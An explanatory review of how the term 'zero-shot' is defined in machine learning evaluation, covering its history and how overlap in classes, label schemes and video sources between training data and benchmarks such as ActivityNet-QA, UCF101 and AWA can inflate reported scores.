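# What "zero-shot" should mean when a model was trained on datasets closely related to the test

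## What a zero-shot claim says, and how its meaning changed

In machine learning, a zero-shot evaluation tests a model on something its developers say they did not train it on. Researchers use such tests to estimate how well the model will handle new material. The term comes from work on classification in the late 2000s. Researchers now also use it for language models, image generators and video models, often without specifying what was new to the model.

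ActivityNet is a collection of web videos of human activities, and ActivityNet-QA is a set of questions and answers about those videos. *Video-ChatGPT* (Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers to train a model to converse about video. For part of that data, annotators added detail to existing captions of ActivityNet videos. For example, they expanded a caption about a woman brushing a horse's mane to include the colour of her jacket and the stable around her. The paper reported the model's score on ActivityNet-QA as zero-shot. *Slot-VLM* (2024) used the same training pairs and also called its ActivityNet-QA score zero-shot. The pairs came from captions and did not draw on the test's questions. Whether the label is right depends on what a zero-shot claim requires developers to keep out of training.

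A *benchmark* is a dataset with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Its makers usually divide it into fixed *splits*, with a training split to learn from, a validation split for choosing settings and a test split for the final score. Developers now train a model on many datasets over several stages, and the *training mixture* is all of those datasets together. The *held-out unit* is whatever is absent from that mixture according to a zero-shot claim, such as an item, a source, a class, a dataset, a task or a period of time. *Overlap* is any relation through which the training data contain information about the test beyond the general skill being tested. It can come from a shared *source collection* (an original pool of videos, images or texts, such as ActivityNet, from which researchers made several datasets). It can also come from a shared *label scheme* (the list of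 classes a dataset uses, with their definitions) or *annotation style* (the habits and rules annotators followed, such as where they mark the start of an event).

### Unseen classes

In *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks* (2008), Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio proposed that a learner could attempt a problem from a description, with very few examples or none. They tested the idea on character recognition and on a ranking problem from drug discovery. In *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (2009), Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues formally defined "zero-shot learning" as learning a classifier f : X → Y that must predict values of Y missing from the training set.

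Their classifier H uses a function S to map the input to a list of properties, then a function L to find the class whose listed properties match best, so that H(x) = L(S(x)). In their example, five yes-or-no questions give "dog" the code 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, meaning that a dog has fur and a tail, cannot breathe underwater, eats meat and is not slow. A model that has learned to detect fur and tails on other animals can then identify a dog without having trained on a picture of one.

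In the experiment, nine people had their brains scanned while they thought about 60 concrete nouns. The researchers trained a model on the scans for 58 of the words, then had it decide which of the two remaining words a scan belonged to. When the researchers described each word using people's answers to 218 questions about it, the model chose correctly 80.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scans for the omitted words came from the same people and the same experiment as the training scans, so the dataset was not new. The words also fell into 12 categories of five, so a model tested on "bear" and "dog" had trained on "cat", "cow" and "horse". The training data lacked only labelled scans for the two tested words, and the method requires giving the model a description of the missing class.

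Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, required the set of training classes, Y^tr, and the set of test classes, Y^ts, to be disjoint (Y^tr ∩ Y^ts = ∅). They applied this rule to every stage. The network that turns images into features is part of the model, so pretraining it on the test classes breaks the rule, as does tuning a method's settings on those classes. The field still allowed variants. In *generalized* zero-shot learning, the model must choose among seen and unseen classes together, which is harder and closer to practical use. In the *transductive* setting, training may include unlabelled images of the unseen classes. Even within this fairly narrow literature, then, "unseen" covered quite different amounts of exposure.

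### Unseen datasets and unseen tasks

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) broadened the term "zero-shot" in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They noted that in computer vision it usually referred to generalization to unseen object categories, but they used it for generalization to unseen datasets. Their paper introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short phrase for each class name ("a photo of a" followed by the name) and picks the closest. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million training examples. Visual N-Grams, the earlier system they compared it with, had reached 11.5%.

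The classes, however, were no longer new, since the developers' search terms for collecting images included the entries of WordNet, the lexical database on which ImageNet's classes are based. Radford and colleagues accepted this because they treated an unseen dataset as a proxy for an unseen task, which was the focus of Larochelle and colleagues. They acknowledged that the proxy has limits. The SVHN benchmark plausibly measures the transcription of street numbers in Google Street View photographs, but it is hard to name the "real" task behind CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures. They argued that zero-shot scores on benchmarks like CIFAR-10 mostly reflect robustness to a change in the kind of image.

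In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained a model called FLAN on a mixture of 62 text datasets that they had rewritten as instructions, a procedure called instruction tuning. They counted a task as unseen only if this tuning had included no dataset of the same task type, whereas some earlier work had required only that the same dataset be absent from training. Their rule did not cover the underlying language model's earlier training on web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia.

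FLAN's best-known result is that it beat the zero-shot scores of the larger model GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. For that comparison, Wei and colleagues used the instruction wording that did best on each dataset's labelled development examples, where these existed. By the standard that Xian and colleagues applied to tuning, this choice of wording draws a small amount of information from labelled examples of the supposedly unseen task.

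### No examples in the prompt

Meanwhile, language-model researchers had begun to use "zero-shot" to describe the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) tested GPT-3 under three conditions. The few-shot prompt contained worked examples of the task, typically 10 to 100, the one-shot prompt contained one, and the zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 71.2% few-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 64.3% zero-shot. All three scores came from the same trained weights, so "zero-shot" here does not describe the training data. Brown and colleagues called "zero-shot transfer" potentially ambiguous in a footnote, and they left open whether the model learns a task on the spot or recognizes a pattern from training.

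A similar usage has since reached image generation. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) uses the term in an "operational" sense, meaning that the model is not finetuned or otherwise adapted to the task and is instructed only through a text prompt. The paper concedes that a generator may still have seen related supervision in training, and nobody outside the company can check this for proprietary models. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) contrasts two current uses of the term. Vision researchers train a model on a task with labels and call it zero-shot when they test the same task on a new benchmark. Language-model researchers use the term for performance from a prompt, but the paper argues that their training corpora are so large that it is unclear what is genuinely zero-shot.

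The meanings have also been confused with one another. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) gives the standard definition as the model never observing samples from the target domain, and cites Palatucci and colleagues, among others. But Palatucci and colleagues' condition concerned classes, and their test samples came from the same domain as their training samples.

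One response is to drop the term. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* (2026) prefers "any-task inference" and argues that the two ideas nearly coincide. If each task is a point drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that a test task exactly equals a training task is zero, so a model that can attempt any task without finetuning almost surely faces an unseen one every time. This no longer holds if the set of tasks is finite, because a model could in principle memorize them all. The mathematics is correct, but it sets a very low bar for "unseen", since a test task that differs from a training task only in the tenth decimal place also counts.

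A model can be zero-shot under one of the four meanings and not under another. The brain-scan classifier meets the condition on classes but not the one on datasets, while CLIP on ImageNet does the reverse. GPT-3 with fifty worked examples in its prompt is not zero-shot by Brown and colleagues' definition, even if its training data did not include the benchmark.

### Two rules for video question answering

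Video question answering, where a model answers questions about a clip, has two incompatible rules for what counts as zero-shot. Yang, Miech and colleagues (2020) set one of them in *Just Ask*, which introduced a zero-shot version of the task that prohibits any manual supervision of visual data during training. They transcribed the speech in narrated how-to videos from the HowTo100M collection and used language models to turn each sentence into a question and an answer, producing 69 million training examples. Those language models learned from text-only questions written by people, which the rule permits because no one labelled a video. *Learning to Answer Visual Questions from Web Videos* (2022), an extended version of the work, keeps the same rule.

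When Meta published Llama 3 in 2024, its developers used a different criterion. They called all their video results zero-shot because they had included no part of the benchmarks in their training or finetuning data. This criterion allowed manual supervision, and they converted existing annotated academic datasets into instructions and had people write questions and answers about videos. None of those results would qualify as zero-shot under the rule in *Just Ask*.

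Neither rule is stricter in every respect. Read literally, the ban on manual supervision would let a developer train on a benchmark's own videos if the captions were machine-written. Yang and colleagues ruled this out for their tests by separately removing the benchmarks' validation and test videos from the training data. Their model still had some information about each benchmark, because at test time it chose from a list of answers taken from that benchmark's training data. The Llama 3 rule does not specify whether an ActivityNet video with a different label is "part of" ActivityNet-QA.

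Without finetuning, the model of Yang and colleagues answered 12.2% of ActivityNet-QA questions correctly, barely more than the 11.6% of a variant that could not see the video. After finetuning on the benchmark, it answered 38.9% correctly. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 56.3%. The systems differ in size and age, and Meta's developers had another language model judge the answers, so the gap between 12.2% and 56.3% does not measure the effect of the two rules, but it does show why the two figures should not be listed together as "zero-shot".

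### Held-out, out-of-distribution and uncontaminated

Writers often treat related terms, such as *held-out*, as synonyms of zero-shot. Held-out examples are those the developers did not train on. Any proper test split consists of them, even if the model was trained on the same benchmark's training split. In that case, the score is *in-domain*, and calling it zero-shot would make the term meaningless.

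*Out-of-distribution* means that test material differs in kind from training material. A benchmark can be unseen and still closely resemble the training data. For example, Yang and colleagues built the iVQA test from HowTo100M videos that were not in their training set, but described it as coming from the same domain. A test can also be out-of-distribution without introducing new classes, as when a classifier trained on photographs of dogs is tested on paintings of dogs. When training data are secret, out-of-distribution tests can still serve as indirect evidence. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* includes tests on manga and paintings, based on a reasonable guess that pixel-by-pixel outlines of objects in such styles make up only a marginal fraction of the training mixture.

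*Uncontaminated* usually means that the test items do not occur in the training data. Brown and colleagues treated contamination as a separate problem. It arises because web text can include the contents of test datasets, and it affects few-shot scores as much as zero-shot ones. When they thought contamination might have inflated a result, they withheld the result or marked it with an asterisk. A search for copied items cannot detect shared classes, sources or annotation styles.

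### Zero-shot with respect to U

The remedy for most of this confusion is to name the held-out unit, in the form "zero-shot with respect to U". The disjointness rule of Xian and colleagues extends easily. Let T be the training mixture and E the test set, and let u(T) and u(E) be the units of kind U that occur in each. A model is zero-shot with respect to U on E if

u(T) ∩ u(E) = ∅.

If U is a set of classes, this is the rule of Xian and colleagues. If U is a set of datasets, it is CLIP's rule, and if U is a set of task types and T covers only instruction tuning, it is FLAN's. The ban in *Just Ask* also fits if U is manually labelled visual data. The requirement that the prompt contain no examples does not fit, because it restricts what the model receives at test time, and a careful writer would state it separately.

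Excluding a dataset from training may not exclude its videos, because researchers reuse videos and one clip may appear in several datasets with different labels. The score that Maaz and colleagues reported is therefore zero-shot with respect to the questions of ActivityNet-QA but not with respect to ActivityNet as a source collection. Whether it is zero-shot with respect to the individual test videos depends on which ActivityNet videos the annotators used. Finding out requires a *dataset lineage* (a record of which datasets were made from which others) and an *overlap audit* (a search of the training data for material related to the test, with a stated method and result).

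## Test classes that also appear in training

Class overlap occurs when the training data contain labelled examples of a class that a test presents as unseen. It often comes from *pretraining*, a first stage of training on a large general dataset. In many zero-shot classifiers, a pretrained network converts each picture or clip into a list of numbers called features. Researchers then train a smaller model on the benchmark's seen classes to match those features with class descriptions. Researchers who carefully divide the benchmark into seen and unseen classes can still overlook the classes in the pretraining data.

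Gowda, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues (2021), in *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition*, wrote the requirement as two conditions. Let Y_p be the set of pretraining classes, Y_s the benchmark's seen classes and Y_u its unseen classes. Then

Y_s ∩ Y_u = ∅ and Y_p ∩ Y_u = ∅.

They wrote that earlier work on action recognition generally kept test classes separate from the seen classes, but that recent methods with pretrained networks did not keep them separate from the pretraining classes. Test classes must be separate from both to count as unseen. The set notation does not define when two labels count as the same class, and researchers have disagreed about that more than about the need for separation.

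### ImageNet classes in image benchmarks

Xian and colleagues checked four image benchmarks against the 1,000 ImageNet classes used to pretrain ResNet-101, the network that supplied their features. Six of the 10 test classes in AWA (Animals with Attributes) were among the 1,000, including the chimpanzee, giant panda and leopard. In aPY, a small benchmark of animals and everyday objects, 7 of the 12 test classes were also among them. The overlap was much smaller in SUN, a benchmark of scene types, and CUB, a benchmark of bird species. Every method they tested was more accurate on the overlapping classes than on the rest.

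They then made new splits with the same number of test classes, none of which are among the 1,000. The table gives the results for ten methods and, separately, for ALE, which scores how well an image's features match a class's listed attributes.

| Benchmark | Old test classes found in ImageNet's 1,000 | ALE accuracy, old to new split | Change across ten methods, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWA | 6 of 10 | 78.6% to 59.9% | −19.7 to −8.7 |
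| aPY | 7 of 12 | 30.9% to 39.7% | −15.8 to +8.8 |
| SUN | 6 of 72 | 59.1% to 58.1% | −5.4 to +1.0 |
| CUB | 1 of 50 | 53.2% to 54.9% | −2.7 to +2.5 |

Scores fell sharply on AWA and changed little on SUN and CUB, which fits the idea that overlap had inflated the old scores. The results on aPY do not fit, because eight of the ten methods did better on the new split even though more than half of the old test classes overlapped. The new aPY test also has 7,924 images, three times as many as the old one. Replacing the test classes evidently changes more than the amount of overlap.

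In an extended version of the study, Xian and colleagues collected new photographs of the same 50 animals, and scores again fell on the new split for all 13 methods they tested. The fall on AWA was therefore not specific to the original photographs, although the new test animals could still be harder to recognize than the old ones. The choice of split also changed the ranking of the methods, which would not have happened if overlap had added the same number of points to every score. On the original AWA photographs, a method called SAE ranked first on the old split (80.6%) and ninth on the new one (53.0%).

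A method called SYNC had a published score of 62.8% on SUN. Its developers told Xian and colleagues that they had used features from a network pretrained on MIT Places, a scene dataset that includes some of SUN's training classes and some of its test classes. With features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, SYNC scored 59.1%.

### The TruZe split for action recognition

Action recognition is the task of naming what people are doing in a short video. Its usual zero-shot benchmarks are UCF101 (101 classes, mostly sports), HMDB51 (51 classes of sports and daily activities) and Olympics (16 sports). Researchers typically divided each benchmark's classes in half at random. Many took their features from a network pretrained on Kinetics-400, a video dataset with 400 action classes.

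Gowda and colleagues compared the benchmark classes with those of Kinetics-400 in two ways. To compare appearance, they ran I3D, a network trained on Kinetics-400, on every benchmark video and noted which Kinetics label it predicted. To compare meaning, they used sen2vec, a model trained on Wikipedia that turns a phrase into a vector, and looked for the Kinetics label closest to each class name. They then removed a class from the test side in any of these cases:

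1. The same class exists in Kinetics-400, as with "archery".
2. One class contains the other. UCF101 has "cricket shot" and "cricket bowling", and Kinetics has "playing cricket". The researchers judged these cases by hand, starting from the closest match in meaning.
3. The comparisons of appearance and meaning both lead to the same Kinetics class. For "apply eye makeup" in UCF101, both led to "filling eyebrows". The researchers confirmed these matches by hand too.

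By this procedure, 70 of the 101 classes in UCF101 overlap with Kinetics-400, as do 29 of the 51 in HMDB51 and 13 of the 16 in Olympics. Gowda and colleagues moved the overlapping classes to the training side, which left 31 test classes in UCF101 and 22 in HMDB51. They dropped Olympics because only three classes remained. They named the result TruZe, for "true zero-shot".

Class names alone are a poor guide to whether a test class also appears in training. "Typing" in UCF101 and "using computer" in Kinetics share no words, but many of the typing videos show people at computers, and I3D labels them "using computer". An earlier mapping based on class names had listed "typing" as absent from Kinetics. Kinetics also has a class called "making pizza", which by name arguably includes UCF101's "pizza tossing". Gowda and colleagues kept "pizza tossing" as an unseen class because, they reported, nobody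 tosses dough in the Kinetics videos. That is reasonable as far as the action is concerned, but a network pretrained on "making pizza" has presumably seen plenty of dough and toppings, which may be enough to pick "pizza tossing" from a list of 31 options.

To measure the effect, they tested six methods on TruZe and on ten random splits with the same numbers of training and test classes.

| Method | UCF101 accuracy, random splits to TruZe | HMDB51 accuracy, random splits to TruZe |
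|---|---|---|
| Latem | 21.4% to 15.5% (down 5.9) | 17.8% to 9.4% (down 8.4) |
| SYNC | 22.1% to 15.3% (down 6.8) | 18.1% to 11.6% (down 6.5) |
| BiDiLEL | 21.3% to 15.7% (down 5.6) | 18.4% to 10.5% (down 7.9) |
| OD | 28.4% to 22.9% (down 5.5) | 30.6% to 21.7% (down 8.9) |
| E2E | 46.6% to 45.5% (down 1.1) | 33.2% to 31.5% (down 1.7) |
| CLASTER | 47.1% to 45.2% (down 1.9) | 36.6% to 33.2% (down 3.4) |

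Accuracy also fell in *few-shot* tests, where the model receives one to five labelled examples of each new class. The largest fall was 17.1 points, for the TRX method on HMDB51. Gowda and colleagues attributed the differences to the overlap with Kinetics.

### Whether overlap explains the fall

The 31 and 22 remaining classes might be harder for any model. TruZe puts every class that resembles a Kinetics class on the training side, so the test classes are farther from everything the model has learned. Gowda and colleagues expected this when they discussed accuracy on unseen classes.

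In *Rethinking Zero-shot Video Classification*, Brattoli, Perona and colleagues (2020) trained the whole network for E2E, one of the six methods, from scratch on Kinetics after removing classes that overlapped with the benchmarks. If overlap were the only cause of the falls, E2E should lose nothing on TruZe, but it loses 1.1 points on UCF101 and 1.7 on HMDB51. Brattoli and colleagues also found that accuracy depends on how far the test classes are from the training classes. They tested on progressively smaller sets of UCF101 classes, each time keeping only those farther from the training classes. A version of their model with fixed, pretrained features eventually dropped to zero accuracy, while E2E remained more accurate.

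Greater difficulty could explain E2E's small losses, but so could remaining overlap, because Brattoli and colleagues had matched classes by name. *End-to-End Semantic Video Transformer for Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (Doshi and Yilmaz, 2022) showed that this filter missed near-identical classes, such as "blowing candles" and "blowing out candles". It removed only 36 of the 700 classes in a later version of Kinetics, whereas Gowda and colleagues found counterparts in the 400-class version for 70 UCF101 classes and 29 HMDB51 classes. The counts are not directly comparable, since several benchmark classes can match one Kinetics class, but the gap is wide.

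Chance could also explain the losses, because TruZe is a single selection of test classes and scores vary considerably between selections. *Cross-modal Representation Learning for Zero-shot Action Recognition* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that its own model's scores had standard deviations of 3.3 points on UCF101 and 3.7 on HMDB51 across ten random selections of half the classes. E2E's losses are well within one standard deviation, but OD's losses of 5.5 and 8.9 points are larger than that.

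The older methods are a bigger problem for the causal claim. Gowda and colleagues described Latem, SYNC and BiDiLEL as using *improved dense trajectories* (IDT), a hand-crafted procedure that tracks moving points through a video. IDT features require no pretraining, so the researchers chose these methods partly as a control. Yet the three methods lose between 5.6 and 8.4 points, about as much as OD, which used I3D features from Kinetics. If the scores in the table come from IDT features, pretraining cannot have caused those losses.

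In a separate comparison, Gowda and colleagues ran the methods with both IDT and I3D features. They reported a negligible difference between TruZe and random splits with IDT and a clear difference with I3D. This is a better test of the causal claim, because only the features change. The result is hard to reconcile with the main table unless the three older methods used I3D there, and they do not say which features those methods used. BiDiLEL's scores on random splits, 21.3% and 18.4%, are close to the 21.4% and 18.9% that Brattoli and colleagues list for the same method with IDT. This suggests that BiDiLEL used IDT in the main table, although the splits had different proportions. The separate comparison also described classes by hand-annotated attributes, which exist for UCF101 but not for HMDB51, so it cannot explain the losses on HMDB51.

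The losses among the newer methods also do not track exposure to Kinetics. CLASTER used the same kind of pretrained features as OD but lost much less. The main table shows that TruZe is harder than an average random split, but not how much of the difference comes from overlap.

### Removing classes from training instead

A more direct test keeps the benchmark as it is and removes the overlapping classes from the training data, so the difficulty of the test stays constant. Brattoli and colleagues required, for every training class c_s and every test class c_t,

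d(c_s, c_t) > τ.

Here d is the cosine distance between the two class names' vectors from word2vec, a model that represents word meanings as vectors. The vector for a name of several words is the average of its word vectors. The threshold τ is 0.05 because the distances showed a gap between pairs very close to 0 and pairs above 0.1. With UCF101 and HMDB51 as the test benchmarks, the rule reduced Kinetics-700 to 664 classes. Adding ActivityNet reduced it to 605.

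Lin and colleagues measured the effect of removing overlapping classes. They trained the same kind of network on three versions of Kinetics and tested it on random halves of UCF101's classes. It scored 58.7% after training on the 664 classes left after filtering, 61.1% with all 400 classes of Kinetics-400, and 69.2% with all 700 classes of Kinetics-700.

The number of training classes varies along with the overlap, which complicates the comparison. Brattoli and colleagues found that a model trained on more classes does better on unseen ones, even when the number of videos stays the same, so a model trained on 664 classes should beat one trained on 400. It scored 2.4 points lower, so the 400-class model's overlap with the test appears to have more than made up for its smaller number of classes. The 700-class model has both more classes and more overlap than the 664-class model, so its 10.5-point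 gain could come partly from the additional classes.

Removing 36 unrelated classes would separate the two effects. The published scores allow a rough version of that test, because researchers also trained models after removing ActivityNet's classes. This took out another 59 classes, none of which the filter had matched to UCF101 or HMDB51. The table gives accuracy on random halves of UCF101, with the number of training classes in brackets. Doshi and Yilmaz's model started from Kinetics-600, where the same filter also removed 36 classes and then 59.

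| Model | All classes | Without the 36 matched to UCF101 or HMDB51 | Without a further 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 69.2 (700) | 58.7 (664) | 55.9 (605) |
| Doshi and Yilmaz | 68.3 (600) | 53.2 (564) | 45.6 (505) |
| Brattoli and colleagues | not reported | 48.0 (664) | 44.1 (605) |

Per class, removing the 36 matched classes from training lowered the accuracy of Lin and colleagues' model about six times as much as removing the 59 others. For Doshi and Yilmaz's model, the ratio was about three. If removing any 36 classes lowered accuracy at the same rate per class as removing the 59, overlap would still account for roughly 9 of the 10.5 points lost by the first model and 10.5 of the 15.1 points lost by the second. The 59 classes are not a random sample, since they resemble ActivityNet classes and may include near-duplicates of UCF101 classes that the filter missed. If they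 do, this calculation understates the effect of overlap. These experiments are better evidence than the TruZe table that overlap inflates scores, because the models compared within each row were tested on the same benchmark.

Overlap can also exaggerate the advantage of a new method. In Doshi and Yilmaz's UCF101 comparison, their model led the next best method by 19.4 points when researchers could train on any class, and by 4.0 points when they had to remove overlapping classes.

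Brattoli and colleagues questioned the results of a rival model, URL, on similar grounds. URL had scored 51.8% on HMDB51, compared with 32.7% for their own model. Its developers had trained it on all of ActivityNet, and Brattoli and colleagues counted 23 classes that its training data shared with the test data. They listed URL's results in their tables but argued that these were not comparable with those of other methods, both because of this overlap and because URL's feature network was far deeper than theirs.

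### Splits that go out of date

Removing training classes takes a lot of compute, because researchers must retrain the network for each new set of benchmarks. Gowda and colleagues therefore preferred a fixed split, which lets anyone use an existing pretrained network. But a fixed split is only valid for the pretraining data that its makers checked. Gowda and colleagues designed their split, TruZe, to avoid overlap with Kinetics-400, and Doshi and Yilmaz noted that Kinetics-600 and Kinetics-700 contain most of TruZe's test classes. A model pretrained on either of those versions can therefore use the split and still break the condition on pretraining classes.

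Doshi and Yilmaz proposed a replacement, Fair ZSL, for models trained on Kinetics-600 or Kinetics-700. They pooled the valid classes from three benchmarks because each had so few left, taking 8 from UCF101, 3 from HMDB51 and 19 from ActivityNet. On these 30 classes, their model scored 36.7%, compared with 30.8% for E2E and 24.3% for CLASTER.

Fair ZSL also excludes test classes that are very unlike anything in training. The reason given is that even a person could not identify archery without ever having seen a bow or come across the idea of shooting. That may be true, but excluding these classes means a Fair ZSL score covers only hand-selected classes that are moderately different from those in training. The score will tend to be higher than one on all the classes the model has not seen.

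*Kinetics* itself can serve as a benchmark, since its later versions added classes. *Elaborative Rehearsal for Zero-shot Action Recognition* (2021) used the Kinetics-400 classes for training and the new classes in Kinetics-600 for testing. Because the makers of Kinetics had renamed, removed or split some classes between versions, the researchers compared videos as well as class names. They did not count a class as new if the same videos had appeared under an old name. They found 220 new classes and divided them at random into 60 for validation and 160 for testing, repeating the division three times.

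Shared videos are more reliable evidence that a class was renamed than similar wording is, but they exist only when one dataset was developed from another. The benchmark can support a claim about unseen classes, but it provides little evidence of how a model handles footage from a different source, because the test and training videos come from the same series of datasets.

Class lists can also overlap across tasks. Some action classes in UCF101 are named after objects, such as "balance beam". A network trained to recognize objects could identify such an action from the equipment alone, even if no action dataset in its training contained that action. When Lin and colleagues tried adding features from an object recognizer, they withheld the object names so that their model could not match them to action names. To apply the condition Y_p ∩ Y_u = ∅ properly, researchers would have to include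 the labels from every pretraining task in Y_p.

### Entity types and object categories

Named-entity recognition is the task of finding names in a text and assigning each a type, such as person, organization or medicine. In a typical zero-shot test, developers train a model such as GLiNER or GoLLIE on datasets with many entity types and test it on datasets they kept out of training. The test datasets often cover separate domains, such as politics, music or science. But a new dataset or domain can still contain entity types the model saw in training, since texts about politics and texts about music both mention people and places.

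The problem has grown as developers have used language models to produce training data. *Familiarity* (Golde, Haller and colleagues, 2024) compares OntoNotes, an older hand-labelled dataset with 18 entity types, with NuNER, which was annotated by a language model and has about 192,000. The researchers trained the GLiNER architecture on five large, automatically produced datasets and tested it on seven benchmarks. Some of the training sets, including NuNER, contained more than 80% of the benchmarks' entity types. No training dataset was also a test dataset, so the results were zero-shot with respect to datasets but mostly not with respect to entity types.

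Models generally did better on types that also occurred in training. The exception was models trained on LitSet, which did better on unseen types than on seen types with fewer than 100 examples. Golde and colleagues attributed this to LitSet's sparse annotations. For types that did occur in training, the F1 score rose by 4 to 8 points with each tenfold increase in examples, depending on the training set. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of entities it finds.

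Golde and colleagues did not recommend banning overlap. A ban would be hard to enforce, they argued, because "corporation" and "organization" can label much the same thing, and fixed training sets could hold back progress in generating data. They proposed instead to report a number, called Familiarity, that measures how close the training types are to the test types. For one test type, the calculation runs as follows:

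1. A language model turns the names of the test type and of every training type into vectors. The similarity of two types is the cosine of their vectors, with negative values set to 0.
2. Each training type's similarity goes into a list as many times as the type occurs in the training data.
3. The list is sorted from high to low, and only the first K values are kept, with K = 1,000 by default.
4. The score is a weighted average in which the value at position k, written s_k, has weight 1/k:

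Familiarity = (Σ s_k / k) / (Σ 1/k), summed over k = 1 to K.

The closest matches get the most weight. Suppose the test type is "person", and the training data contain ten examples labelled "person" and thousands whose labels have a similarity of 0.5 to "person". The ten exact matches raise the score from 0.5 to about 0.70, although they make up only 1% of the list. A benchmark's score is the average of the scores for its types.

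Across the five training sets, higher Familiarity went with higher F1. NERetrieve had the lowest of both (0.563 and 28.7), and AskNews the highest (0.899 and 58.5). These datasets also differ in their texts and annotation density, so the pattern does not isolate the effect of the types. For a more controlled test, Golde and colleagues filtered single datasets by how close their types were to the test types. A model trained on the closest types in NuNER reached an F1 of 45.8, compared with 28.0 for one trained on the most distant types.

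The same filtering on PileNER, another of the training sets, gave a less orderly result: 45.8 for the closest types, 30.8 for a middle group and 33.3 for the most distant. Within each training set, the correlation between a type's Familiarity and its F1 score was moderate, from 0.30 to 0.52. Familiarity can therefore flag a large difference between training sets but is too coarse to correct a score. It also does not account for what the underlying language model learned about a type from ordinary text before this training. Because it compares only names, it cannot detect that one dataset labels a performer "artist" and another "musician".

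Label schemes overlap similarly in object detection, the task of locating and naming the objects in a picture. Developers often train detectors on Objects365, which has 365 object categories, and then report zero-shot results on COCO, an older benchmark whose 80 categories all appear in Objects365. If the training data included no COCO images, the results are zero-shot with respect to COCO's images, but the detector was trained on labelled examples of every category in the test.

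## Test videos drawn from the same sources as training videos

Source overlap occurs when training and test videos come from the same source collection, even if the datasets have different names, labels and tasks.

### Ten collections behind more than 40 datasets

Suitable videos are hard to find, so researchers who need a new dataset often write new labels for videos that others have already collected. *LLaVA-Video* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 40 public datasets that pair video with language and found that most of the videos came from ten collections. Three of these hold general web video: HD-VILA-100M, InternVid-10M and VIDAL (YouTube Shorts). ActivityNet, Kinetics-700 and Charades show human activities, which in Charades take place mostly at home. The other four are VidOR (videos uploaded by users), YouCook2 (cooking), Something-Something v2 (people handling objects)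 and Ego4D (footage from cameras that people wear).

AGQA, which tests whether a model understands relations in space and time, and STAR, which tests reasoning about situations, both use videos from Charades. NExT-QA and IntentQA also share a video source, as *MM1.5* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) notes. EgoSchema, a test of long first-person videos, uses footage from Ego4D. Datasets that teach models when events happen also draw on existing video collections, according to *A Survey on Video Temporal Grounding with Multimodal Large Language Model* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Moment-10M, for example, uses videos sampled from YT-Temporal-1B.

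Language models have made it much easier to relabel existing videos. Zhang and colleagues built their training set, LLaVA-Video-178K, by selecting 178,510 videos from all ten collections and having GPT-4o write 1.3 million captions, questions and answers. Any model trained on it will have seen videos from the same sources as a large part of the field's benchmarks.

The LLaVA-Video researchers also used the sources of their training videos to explain their scores. They suggested that the model had improved on three benchmarks of mostly YouTube video because its training data included so much YouTube video. On EgoSchema, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.3%, compared with 60.1% for an earlier model of the same size, and they attributed the lower score to a smaller share of first-person video in training. They did not test either explanation separately.

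### Same video, same collection, recreated scene

Source overlap comes in three degrees. In *same-video overlap*, a test video also appears in training with different labels. For example, a clip might have a caption in the training data and a question in the test. In this case, v(T) ∩ v(E) ≠ ∅, where v(T) and v(E) are the sets of videos in the training mixture and the test.

In *same-collection overlap*, the training and test sets share no videos, but some of their videos come from the same collection. If v gives the set of videos and c the set of collections for training data T and test data E, then v(T) ∩ v(E) = ∅ and c(T) ∩ c(E) ≠ ∅. The model has learned from footage that the same people gathered in the same way as the test footage, with similar activities, lengths and camera work.

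In *recreated-scene overlap*, the training data contain an artificial copy of a test scene. KITTI is a benchmark of driving footage from a car in and around Karlsruhe, Germany. To make Virtual KITTI, researchers rebuilt five KITTI sequences in a game engine and rendered them with different weather, lighting and camera angles. The engine supplies exact labels, such as the distance to every object. Virtual KITTI contains no KITTI frames, so a search for shared videos would find nothing, but a model trained on it has still trained on the road layouts and vehicle movements of those five sequences. This affects a KITTI score only if the test includes the original sequences or other footage of the same places.

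### Two zero-shot scores on ActivityNet-QA

Maaz and colleagues built 100,000 training pairs from ActivityNet for Video-ChatGPT. About 30% came from the captions that human annotators had expanded. For the other 70%, image models described individual frames, and GPT-3.5 merged the descriptions into a single caption. GPT-3.5 also turned the captions into questions and answers. Video-ChatGPT's zero-shot score on ActivityNet-QA was 35.2%. In *LongVLM*, Weng, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a different model on the same pairs and reported a zero-shot score of 47.6% on the same benchmark.

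The ActivityNet-QA test has 8,000 questions about 800 ActivityNet videos. Maaz and colleagues describe the source of their training videos as a subset of ActivityNet-200 and do not name a split. The training and test videos therefore come from the same collection, but the two papers do not establish whether any of the 800 test videos were also used for training.

The scores show no obvious benefit from the shared source. Maaz and colleagues compared Video-ChatGPT with another model, VideoChat, on four benchmarks. Video-ChatGPT led by 8.7 points on ActivityNet-QA, 8.6 on MSVD-QA, 4.3 on MSRVTT-QA and 17.0 on TGIF-QA. If training on ActivityNet had helped much more with ActivityNet questions than with others, the lead on ActivityNet-QA should stand out, but it does not. This is weak evidence, because VideoChat had its own training data and strengths.

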